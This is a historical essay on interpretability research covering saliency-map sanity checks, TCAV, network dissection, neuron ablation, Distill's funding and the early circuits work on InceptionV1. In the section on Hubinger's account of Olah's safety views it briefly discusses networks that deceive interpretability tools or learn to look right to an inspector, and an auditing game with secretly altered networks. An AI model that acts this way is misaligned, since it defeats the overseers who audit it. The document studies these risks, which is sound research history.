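A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what the network had learned and checked whether the map changed, whereas Kindermans and colleagues had looked for changes in the map while keeping the network's behaviour fixed.

Their first test randomizes the weights:

1. Compute a saliency map for a photograph with a trained network.
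2. Replace the weights of the top layer, next to the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

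For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, and randomized it in 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. A network is trained until it has memorized more than 95% of these labels, though it does no better than chance on new images. The test then compares its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same for a network trained on these as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

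| Method | How it makes the map | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the maps of the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their average slopes | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but blocks negative signals on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |
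| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply slopes by pixel values or by differences from a baseline | Mixed |

The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the signs became unrelated to those in the original maps almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the photograph was still visible. A black pixel has zero brightness, so multiplying it by any gradient gives zero, and a white digit on a black background keeps its shape in the map whatever the network's weights are. GradCAM passed only by some measures. By structural similarity, a standard way of comparing images, its maps stayed about as close to the original as those of guided backpropagation.

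Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detectors, classical programs that mark sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, and the results looked strikingly similar. To explain how this can happen, they used a network with one small filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the slope for a pixel depends only on which nearby positions are active. In an evenly lit region, the positions are either all active or all inactive, so all the pixels have the same slope. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, so the slope changes too, and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

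The researchers, most of them at Google Brain, hoped that explanations could help satisfy regulators, debug models and reveal bias. People who deploy machine learning have these concerns whatever their views on advanced AI. Two years later, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) acknowledged an Open Philanthropy Fellowship for Adebayo, so a major funder of AI safety was by then supporting one of the leading critics of saliency maps. Adebayo had already taken up the subject at Google, so the fellowship cannot explain that choice.

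### Do the tests themselves mislead?

The first objection came from elsewhere in Google, before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. Four of its six authors had already reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* that for integrated gradients, the similarity came from the analysis. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels zero attribution in any network. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation, so two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half the entries, in the same places, are set to zero.

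The workshop paper had also ignored the signs of the values. The correlation fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, and to about 0.4 when they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels. Multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers also gives a correlation of about 0.4. They cautioned that these results did not make the methods trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues then reported results both with and without signs in the longer paper, so its findings on integrated gradients are mixed. The two groups largely agree about the numbers. They have not settled whether a person looking at the map would notice the difference, and Sundararajan and Taly conceded that this question needed more work.

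Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first of two groups of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so the method responds to the weights at least sometimes. For an ordinary photograph of a bird, however, trained and random networks still give nearly the same map, so this result is little help to someone interpreting such a photograph's map.

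Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with using the tests to rank methods. A map of random noise would do extremely well, because it would be different every time. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may be part of the reason they pass. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should remain unimportant however the top layers change, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

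They then replaced regions of photographs with blurred copies to test whether the regions each map marked as important affected the class score. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the sanity checks. This result counts against using the sanity checks to rank methods. However, a program that only finds the main object might also do well on the blurring test, because that object usually affects the class score.

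Several critics had a stake in the outcome. Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent integrated gradients, and members of Binder's team had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on randomization tests. Their arguments could still be right, and the one about noise seems correct. But none of these objections refutes the narrower claim by Adebayo and colleagues that a map can look convincing to a person and contain very little about what the network learned, so I give that claim more weight.

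Researchers still use the layer-by-layer test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Concepts as directions

Some of the same people at Google were also working on an alternative to saliency maps. Been Kim, who had worked on both critical papers, led the development of Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) objected that saliency maps explain one photograph at a time and only in terms of pixels, whereas people think in concepts such as stripes.

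To find out whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates how much the zebra score would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in that direction:

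S = g·v

where g lists the slopes of the zebra score with respect to the layer's neurons. In a layer of two neurons with g = (3, −1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), S is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so more "stripedness" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5.

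They applied the method to InceptionV1 and Inception v3. Stripes mattered to the class "zebra" and red to "fire engine", and the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". With only 30 pictures of each concept, they also found that arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried did. This fits the pictures of dumbbells with arms that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka had published in 2015.

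In another experiment, the TCAV paper tested explanations against a roughly known right answer. It trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which were wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. For cabs, the networks had relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

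The comparison is somewhat unfair to saliency maps because TCAV received the two candidate concepts in advance and returned a number for each, while people had to work out the answer from coloured pixels. The comparison also covered only two kinds of map and three classes. But people do use saliency maps this way, and the result suggests that they should not be confident in their conclusions.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, and it does not explain how the network computes them. It can also be manipulated, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) presented adversarial attacks designed to show this.

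Kim and colleagues wanted interpretability partly to ensure that models "reflect our values". Their examples concern gender and race, so they probably had fairness in mind rather than AI alignment. They thanked Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert for the use of their DeepDream code, which shows that the two lines of work at Google were connected.

### Are neurons better than random directions?

TCAV looks for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron is just one possible direction, but feature visualization had mostly focused on single neurons. This focus had been in doubt since 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

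Christian Szegedy, who later led the work on InceptionV1, and six colleagues took a set of images that the network had not trained on and found those that activated a given neuron most. The images usually had something in common, such as a rounded stroke in a digit. They then chose a random direction v and found the images with the largest value of

φ(x)·v

where φ(x) is the list of activations in the layer for image x. These images seemed to have just as much in common. The team saw the same thing on MNIST and on AlexNet, and concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

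The evidence was thin, however, because the researchers judged the images by eye and published a few rows of examples. If similar pictures produce similar activations, the pictures that score highest along almost any direction will resemble each other, and people are good at finding a description that fits. A proper comparison would define in advance what counts as a meaning, then count how many neurons and how many random directions have one.

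Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this at MIT. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled regions with nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above it. They then measured how well these regions matched the labelled regions for each concept:

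IoU = area in both / area in either

Suppose a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps cover 300, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 350 pixels, so the score is 50/350, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector in each layer.

"Network Dissection" (2017) tested the 2013 claim that random directions are as meaningful as individual neurons. It applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network would classify every photograph as before. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the claim were true. Smaller rotations caused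 smaller losses.

This is much stronger evidence than the rows of pictures from 2013, and it shows that the network's neurons match human concepts far better than chance, but not that each neuron has one clear meaning. The threshold score of 0.04 is low, and the method uses only the strongest activations and gives each neuron only its best label. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of things, including one whose picture combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels fitted neurons that had an agreed meaning. People accepted 71% of these labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels written by people.

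The match between neurons and concepts also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, barely changed accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%) but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the network rotate its neurons more easily during training. By their count, InceptionV1 had more detectors than AlexNet but fewer than VGG and ResNet.

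Funders of this work included the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, Toyota, Google and Amazon. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also acknowledges the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

### Removing neurons

A neuron might match a concept well and still make no difference to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, investigated this at DeepMind by switching neurons off. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

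selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average across all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. The team set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased.

Removing selective neurons did not do notably more damage than removing others. In a small network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective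 neurons were also no more important than others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that removing neurons reduced performance more in networks trained to memorise shuffled labels than in networks trained on true labels. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and warned that activation maximization, the approach used in *Feature Visualization*, "may be misleading".

But they had measured selectivity for classes, and they said that the results might not apply to features. A neuron that detects only wheels would respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity could be low. The experiment therefore counts against treating neurons as detectors of whole classes, but it provides much less evidence about whether they detect parts and textures.

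Bolei Zhou, who had led the earlier work on object detectors in scene classifiers, and three colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) that average accuracy had hidden the damage to individual classes. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half the neurons in the same layer, removing just that neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

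With 365 classes and 200 test photographs in each, the worst-hit class will always look somewhat bad by chance. The team partly addressed this by showing that removing random directions instead of neurons did less damage to the worst-hit class. The classes that suffered were also related to what the removed neuron detected. Without a waterfall detector, for example, the network did worse on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. The team confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found it a good guide to its largest effect on any one class. The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that many neurons are specialised and matter to a few classes.

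Removing neurons from a trained network does not show whether it could have learned to perform as well without selective neurons. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and nearly to zero with a drop of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks can evidently do well without class-selective neurons, but such neurons may still have a function in networks where ordinary training produces them.

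### The position in 2020

When Olah and colleagues introduced their work on circuits in March 2020, they wrote that "the community is divided" over whether networks consist of meaningful features. They said many researchers took the existence of meaningful neurons almost for granted, while many others thought earlier examples were mistakes. They found the disagreement hard to pin down, partly because people lacked words for the difference between detecting an object and detecting a texture that usually appears with it.

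Saliency maps remained popular despite the criticism, but researchers could no longer treat a plausible map as evidence that they understood a network. Olah's group, which later chose the word "mechanistic" partly to set its work apart from saliency, wanted to explain neurons by tracing how the weights build each one's response from those in the previous layer. Bau, Morcos, Zhou and their colleagues had compared neurons with labels and measured the effect of removing them, but had not traced the weights in this way.

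## Who backed Distill and OpenAI's Clarity team, and why, 2017 to 2021

Olah and his collaborators published their main articles on image networks, from *Feature Visualization* to *Zoom In*, in Distill, an online journal that he and Shan Carter founded while both worked at Google Brain. A funder concerned about advanced AI helped pay for a prize linked to the journal. By 2019, Olah was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI and had a detailed argument for why the work would make AI safer. Little of that argument appeared in the articles, so people who read only the articles could have a quite different idea of the research's purpose from people who read only the AI safety forums.

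### A journal for explanations

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* on Google's research blog on 20 March 2017. They named as collaborators OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Distill's articles were web pages that readers could experiment with. In one, readers could hover over a diagram of a network with a memory to see how its attention moved from one memory to another. Some later articles came with notebooks of code that ran in the browser, and more than 6,000 people had opened one of these notebooks by August 2018.

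Olah and Carter explained the thinking behind the journal in *Research Debt* (2017). They compare a research field to a mountain that every newcomer has to climb, and argue that poor explanations and half-digested ideas make it needlessly steep. They call the accumulated burden research debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up by writing hasty code. Part of their argument is arithmetic. In a field of N people who all want to follow each other's work, each person explains one body of work but has to understand N − 1 others:

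effort per person = a + b(N − 1)

Suppose, hypothetically, that each researcher has 1,000 hours a year to explain their own work and understand their colleagues' work. If each spends 50 hours explaining and needs 10 hours to understand each colleague, the field can grow to 96 people before they can no longer keep up with everyone else's work. If each spends 100 hours explaining, and this halves the time needed to understand each colleague to 5 hours, the limit rises to 181. Beyond the limit, people specialise and the field fragments.

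Olah and Carter thought many researchers wanted to write better explanations but got no academic credit for doing so. A journal with peer review and entries in Google Scholar was supposed to provide that credit.

These reasons concern scientific communication, as does nearly everything the founders published about Distill's purpose. Two passages hint at a further motive. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, includes a short paragraph on making machine learning techniques transparent "so we can understand and safely control how they work". "Safely control" could refer to superintelligence or to a medical classifier, and the home page does not make clear which. Nielsen (2017), the physicist who had taught Olah about neural networks, wrote in Y Combinator's announcement that Distill's connections to "humane AI" were among the ideas that most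 excited him, but he did not elaborate.

Nielsen, Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI and the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow sat on the journal's steering committee. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's site, also lists Mike Bostock, who created a popular library for drawing data on web pages, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*. Their combined expertise suited a journal about explaining machine learning with good graphics.

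### The prize and Open Philanthropy's $25,000

Alongside the journal, the founders announced the Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning, which was to give $10,000 awards for outstanding explanations published anywhere. According to Distill, the prize's initial endowment of $125,000 came from Olah, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Olah and Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 each, and the other three gave the remaining $75,000. Brockman and Karpathy announced OpenAI's support for the journal in a separate post (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017).

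None of this money was for research on image networks or for the journal. The prize was legally separate from the journal and gave no preference to its articles.

In Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, the funder files its grant of March 2017 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and names three possible benefits:

- A culture of deeply understanding machine-learning systems could make undesirable side effects less likely.
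- The prize could help Open Philanthropy to find and get to know researchers who think and write clearly, and who might also be willing to think clearly about risks from advanced AI.
- Clear explanations could make machine learning more interpretable over time and so help to reduce those risks, though this was "not a major consideration" in the decision.

Open Philanthropy had a safety motive for this grant, but it was hoping for a healthier research culture and useful contacts. Its explanation makes it very unlikely that the grant was early safety funding for interpretability, although a reader could easily get that impression from a database that lists it under AI risk with Olah's journal in the title. The disclaimer is believable because a funder worried about AI risk had every reason to claim the third benefit if it could. The page is an imperfect record of the decision, because Daniel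 Dewey, who investigated the grant, reviewed the text but did not write it, and Distill's staff also reviewed it.

Open Philanthropy also estimated that, without its money, the prize would have had a 60% chance of going ahead at the same quality, a 30% chance of going ahead at lower quality, and a 10% chance of not happening at all. It still expected its help with administration to be significant. These estimates cover only the prize, which was for explanations, and have no bearing on whether Olah would have continued studying neurons. Google was paying his salary at the time.

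In *Distill Update 2018*, Distill's editors admitted that they had not yet awarded the first of the prizes. They had received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that they had no good way to judge. They also blamed their own perfectionism for the delay.

### Criticism and the end of the journal

When Distill launched, some academics who admired its articles said online that they didn't have time to make anything similar or to learn the web programming it required.

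Fifteen months later, The Scholarly Kitchen published a harsher attack, *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018), by Kent Anderson, a publishing executive. He counted 26 authors in the journal to date, 21 of them Google employees. He also counted 12 of the 26 as editors, but he got that number by adding up the articles of three people, Olah (six), Carter (five) and Arvind Satyanarayan (one), so he was evidently counting bylines rather than people. Google owned the web domain. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson could find no record of it as a separate legal entity, and the editors did not answer his emails. He suspected, without direct evidence, that Google kept quiet about its role to avoid the legal duties of a publisher.

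Anderson's long career in the industry that Distill was trying to change may explain some of his tone, but the pattern he described was real. Distill's editors volunteered alongside their research jobs, and most of its authors worked for Google. Google therefore supported the journal mainly by employing the people who wrote for it, though that tells us little about why they wrote.

Distill barred editors from reviewing their own papers, appointed an outside "acting editor" for those papers, and made the reviews of every published article public, but complaints continued. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that some people thought it "corrupt that we publish in our own journal", and that he had not foreseen how political running a journal would be.

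In July 2021 the editors suspended Distill for a year, and the suspension later became indefinite. They wrote in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that they no longer believed in their original theory. In their view, open-minded institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, conservative ones ignored it even in a journal, and few fell in between. They had also concluded that the main obstacle was the difficulty of making the articles, not lack of credit, and that few people had both the scientific and design skills, much as the sceptics had said at the launch. Olah estimated that an article took about five times the effort of a typical paper.

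Distill's editors often spent 50 hours or more helping an author and then had to decide whether to reject the article. To avoid looking corrupt, they had held back several articles of their own that they thought were valuable. Several volunteers burned out.

### From Google to OpenAI

Olah moved to OpenAI during this period. He told 80,000 Hours that after a few years at Google he had formed a strong and "very idiosyncratic" vision of interpretability research and wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted to try open-notebook science, in which researchers publish their work as they go instead of waiting for a finished paper. His manager and Jeff Dean were supportive, but the three agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it. At OpenAI he founded the Clarity team, which he led until December 2020.

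By this account, he wanted room to do things his own way. None of the reasons he gave here is about safety, although his audience would have liked to hear one that was. OpenAI's declared interest in safety may well have attracted him too, and earlier in the interview he gave safety as one reason for caring how networks work.

Olah, Carter, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov wrote *Zoom In*, the Clarity team's 2020 introduction to circuits. They report that Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built tools for it. Goh extended this work, and Cammarata then worked on much larger circuits and brought in ideas from systems biology, which studies how networks of genes and proteins work together. Schubert analysed one family of neurons in detail. Petrov and Carter built infrastructure, with help from Schubert and Cammarata.

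At least some of the people who joined Olah's team had no known background in AI safety. Goh had written a Distill article on the mathematics of momentum, a standard method for speeding up training, and the journal's editors described him as one of a group of "optimization researchers". Carter was a software engineer who had long made visual explanations. Schubert had worked on *Feature Visualization* at Google. All three had written for Distill before joining the team, so the journal may have been more useful for finding Olah collaborators than for reducing research debt.

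*Zoom In* acknowledges a similarly mixed group. It thanks OpenAI for institutional support, about a dozen people from neuroscience, and the vision researchers Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and Christian Szegedy. It also thanks Daniel Dewey, who had investigated the Distill grant, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had recently written up Olah's views on how interpretability could help AI safety.

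### The safety case in Hubinger's words

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Hubinger, is the fullest record of Olah's safety argument from these years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, but warns that it is all his own interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believes. Olah asked him to stress how much colleagues on the Clarity team and elsewhere had influenced his thinking. Hubinger gives four ways interpretability might help with AGI safety, in Olah's order of importance.

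The first is auditing, in which developers would use interpretability tools before releasing a system to check what it had learned. If it had picked up a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could throw it away and train another. Ideally they would run these checks throughout development, not just at the end.

Carter and his colleagues discovered that adding a baseball to an image could make a network label a grey whale as a great white shark, but only because they happened to compare two promising classes. An auditor needs a method that finds such flaws without relying on luck. The Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must then work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking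 at the network's mistakes.

This test is sensible and much more demanding than asking whether a picture looks convincing. It is still easier than a real audit, because the second player knows there is something to find. Hubinger also cautions that auditing helps only as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the case many safety researchers worry about most.

Olah's second hope was deliberate design, in which engineers improve a network by understanding it rather than by trying changes until a score goes up. Zeiler and Fergus had made almost the same argument in 2013 because they wanted better classifiers. Olah added that people who know why a system works should also have a better idea of how it can fail. He also expected attitudes to change, as they would among people who had only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood. They may see nothing wrong with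 plans for a bigger pile, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when a plan lacks one.

The third is feedback on process, in which a trainer could reward or penalise a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. The danger is that the network learns only to look right to the inspector. Hubinger connects this with "model diffing", another Clarity team project, which is a systematic way of comparing the concepts in two networks. A supervisor might use it to track what a network is learning during training.

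The last and most speculative idea is microscope AI. Safety researchers mostly assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. Olah wondered whether people could instead train a network only to predict data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which most people use for its translations. Using it as a microscope would give them access to everything it has implicitly learned about language. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete such systems, so he placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

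All four depend on people being able to understand a large network almost completely, which many safety researchers doubted. Olah imagined turning a network back into readable code, possibly as long as the Linux kernel. He expected very simple models to be easy to understand, and somewhat better ones to be confusing because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts. He thought networks would then become clearer as they improved, up to roughly human level, after which their concepts might become alien. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. The counts of concept detectors in *Network Dissection* broadly fit his prediction, but they cover only image classifiers from a few years, and those are far from AGI.

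### Would it speed up AI?

Hubinger writes that interpretability would probably also help people build more powerful systems sooner, and that Olah agreed this was a drawback. Olah thought the outcome depended on whether engineers who understand their networks can beat automated methods that search through thousands of designs. If they can, he expected AI to advance faster, but also the field to move towards careful design, which should help safety a great deal. If they can't, interpretability will neither speed up AI nor cause that shift, but it will still be useful for auditing.

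This shows that the benefit and the downside would probably arrive together, but not that the benefit is larger. It also omits a third possibility, that researchers use interpretability to improve a network and otherwise work as before. Something similar had already happened after Zeiler and Fergus improved on AlexNet, when machine learning continued largely by trial and error.

By 2021 Olah sounded less worried. He told 80,000 Hours that around the time he left Google he "didn't really see any downside" to being very public about interpretability research. His view may have changed, he may have thought the downside too small to mention, or Hubinger may have given the concern more weight than Olah did.

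### What Olah's group put in print

At least one of the four arguments was in print before Hubinger wrote. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah and his co-authors published in March 2018, has a passage on training networks with human feedback that Hubinger quotes in full. The passage says such feedback may fail if a network's problem rarely shows up while people are watching. If people could also give feedback on how the network reaches its decisions, they might train it to make the right ones "for the right reasons". The passage adds, in brackets, the warning about networks that learn to fool the interface.

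Olah therefore held a version of the third argument while he was still at Google, so it cannot have come from Hubinger's questions or OpenAI's interests. But the passage is about models in general and does not mention AGI. Its concern also applies to a bank's loan software that gives sensible answers for bad reasons.

The microscope idea is even older. In an earlier essay on visualizing representations, Olah compared a neural network to a telescope, which interests people mainly for what it shows them about the stars. He presented this as a way to learn from data, and the passage Hubinger quotes from the essay is not about AI safety. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues express the same hope in passing, that studying networks might teach people better ways to think about the world.

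The rest of *Zoom In* argues from natural science. Besides the microscope and the cell, it uses historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a field that does not yet agree on what to study or how to judge results. The main text does not argue that the work will make advanced AI safer. It comes closest to discussing social consequences when it remarks that, if different networks turn out to have little in common, researchers might have to focus on a few models "of particular societal importance".

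Accounts of Distill's purpose also differ. Hubinger describes the journal as part of the safety plan. In his account, Olah wanted machine learning researchers to care less about benchmark scores and more about understanding, and Distill was to be an "adapter" that let them make that switch without ruining their careers. Olah also used the word "adapter" in his 2021 interview, but there he meant a way to get universities to count tutorials and interactive articles that they otherwise would not.

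### Three ways to read the difference

One explanation is that Olah's group wrote for different audiences. *Zoom In* ends by discussing the worry that other researchers don't take interpretability seriously because it is too qualitative. Such readers were more likely to be persuaded by the history of the microscope than by AGI, a subject many of them distrusted. Olah had dealt with this distrust before, when he and Amodei deliberately played down extreme scenarios in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Distill itself was open to work on AI safety, and had already published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

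Or the group may have meant what it wrote. *Zoom In* has six authors, and a joint article tends to give the reasons they all share. Olah's 2021 account of why he chose the subject fits this reading. He compared research to a market in which one can do well by noticing what others undervalue. He said that caring about safety was one way to notice, but that much of his own work was instead a bet that anyone who puts in enough effort can really understand a neural network.

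The 2018 passage and Hubinger's account show that Olah had the safety argument before he left OpenAI to help start Anthropic. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the argument came after the earliest work and that people then read it back into that work. Hubinger was a safety researcher who asked how the work would help with AGI, and a person asked that will give an orderly answer whether or not it was their original motive. Hubinger also says that these thoughts had not really been recorded before. His account is good evidence of what Olah believed in 2019, but much weaker evidence of why he had made *Feature Visualization* two years earlier.

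The first two readings are compatible, and together they fit the documents best. Distill is the clearest case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described the journal as an attempt to get people credit for good explanations. If he had been fitting his reasons to his listeners, he would probably have presented it there as a safety project. That makes the simpler story of its founding more believable, and suggests that the safety purpose in Hubinger's version was at most secondary.

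By contrast, Olah's work leading the Clarity team can fairly be described as partly motivated by safety. By 2019 he had a worked-out safety case, and one of the team's main projects, the auditing game, was meant to prepare for catching dangerous flaws in more advanced systems. Nobody recorded the views of Goh, Cammarata, Schubert, Petrov or Carter in the same way, so it is unclear whether they shared his reasons.

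## The circuits work on InceptionV1, 2018 to 2021

Feature visualization showed Olah and his colleagues what each neuron in InceptionV1 responds to, but not how the network computes that response. From 2018, Olah, and later the whole Clarity team at OpenAI, studied the network's weights to find out. They published the results in Distill between March 2020 and April 2021 as a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. Distill introduced the thread as an attempt to go through the network's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one, and labelled its contents "early stage exploratory research".

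### Three claims

Olah and colleagues began the thread with *Zoom In*, which makes three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction, often just a single neuron, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. Many of the circuits they examined have fewer than a dozen features.
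3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They called this universality.

Olah and colleagues described all three claims as speculative. They followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, and the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even at the risk of being wrong.

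Other researchers had already suggested versions of the first and third claims, as *Zoom In* acknowledges. The claim about circuits was new. It depends on the claim about features, because a weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons detect.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team's most thorough study was of curve detectors. Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain head or car detectors. Curves lie between the two in complexity, and a program can draw as many as an experimenter wants. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in InceptionV1's fifth layer (which the team called mixed3b). All ten respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

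*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. **Feature visualization.** Optimised images show curves, even when the search also rewards variety.
2. **Photographs.** The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle.
3. **Synthetic images.** The neurons respond to drawn curves, and much less to straight lines and sharp corners.
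4. **Joint tuning.** As an experimenter rotates a photograph, one neuron's response fades and its neighbour's grows.
5. **Construction.** The weights from earlier layers amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. **Use.** The later neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. **Reconstruction.** Someone who sets the weights by hand, following the supposed procedure, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

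Most of the detailed measurements concern one neuron, number 379, which is active in 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, and the most negative values before the ReLU came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

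Most of the images that activate the neuron, however, do so only weakly. The team therefore weighted each image by how strongly it activated the neuron, as a rough measure of the image's influence on the rest of the network. If 99 images activate a neuron at strength 1 and one image activates it at strength 99, the one image accounts for half of the neuron's total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

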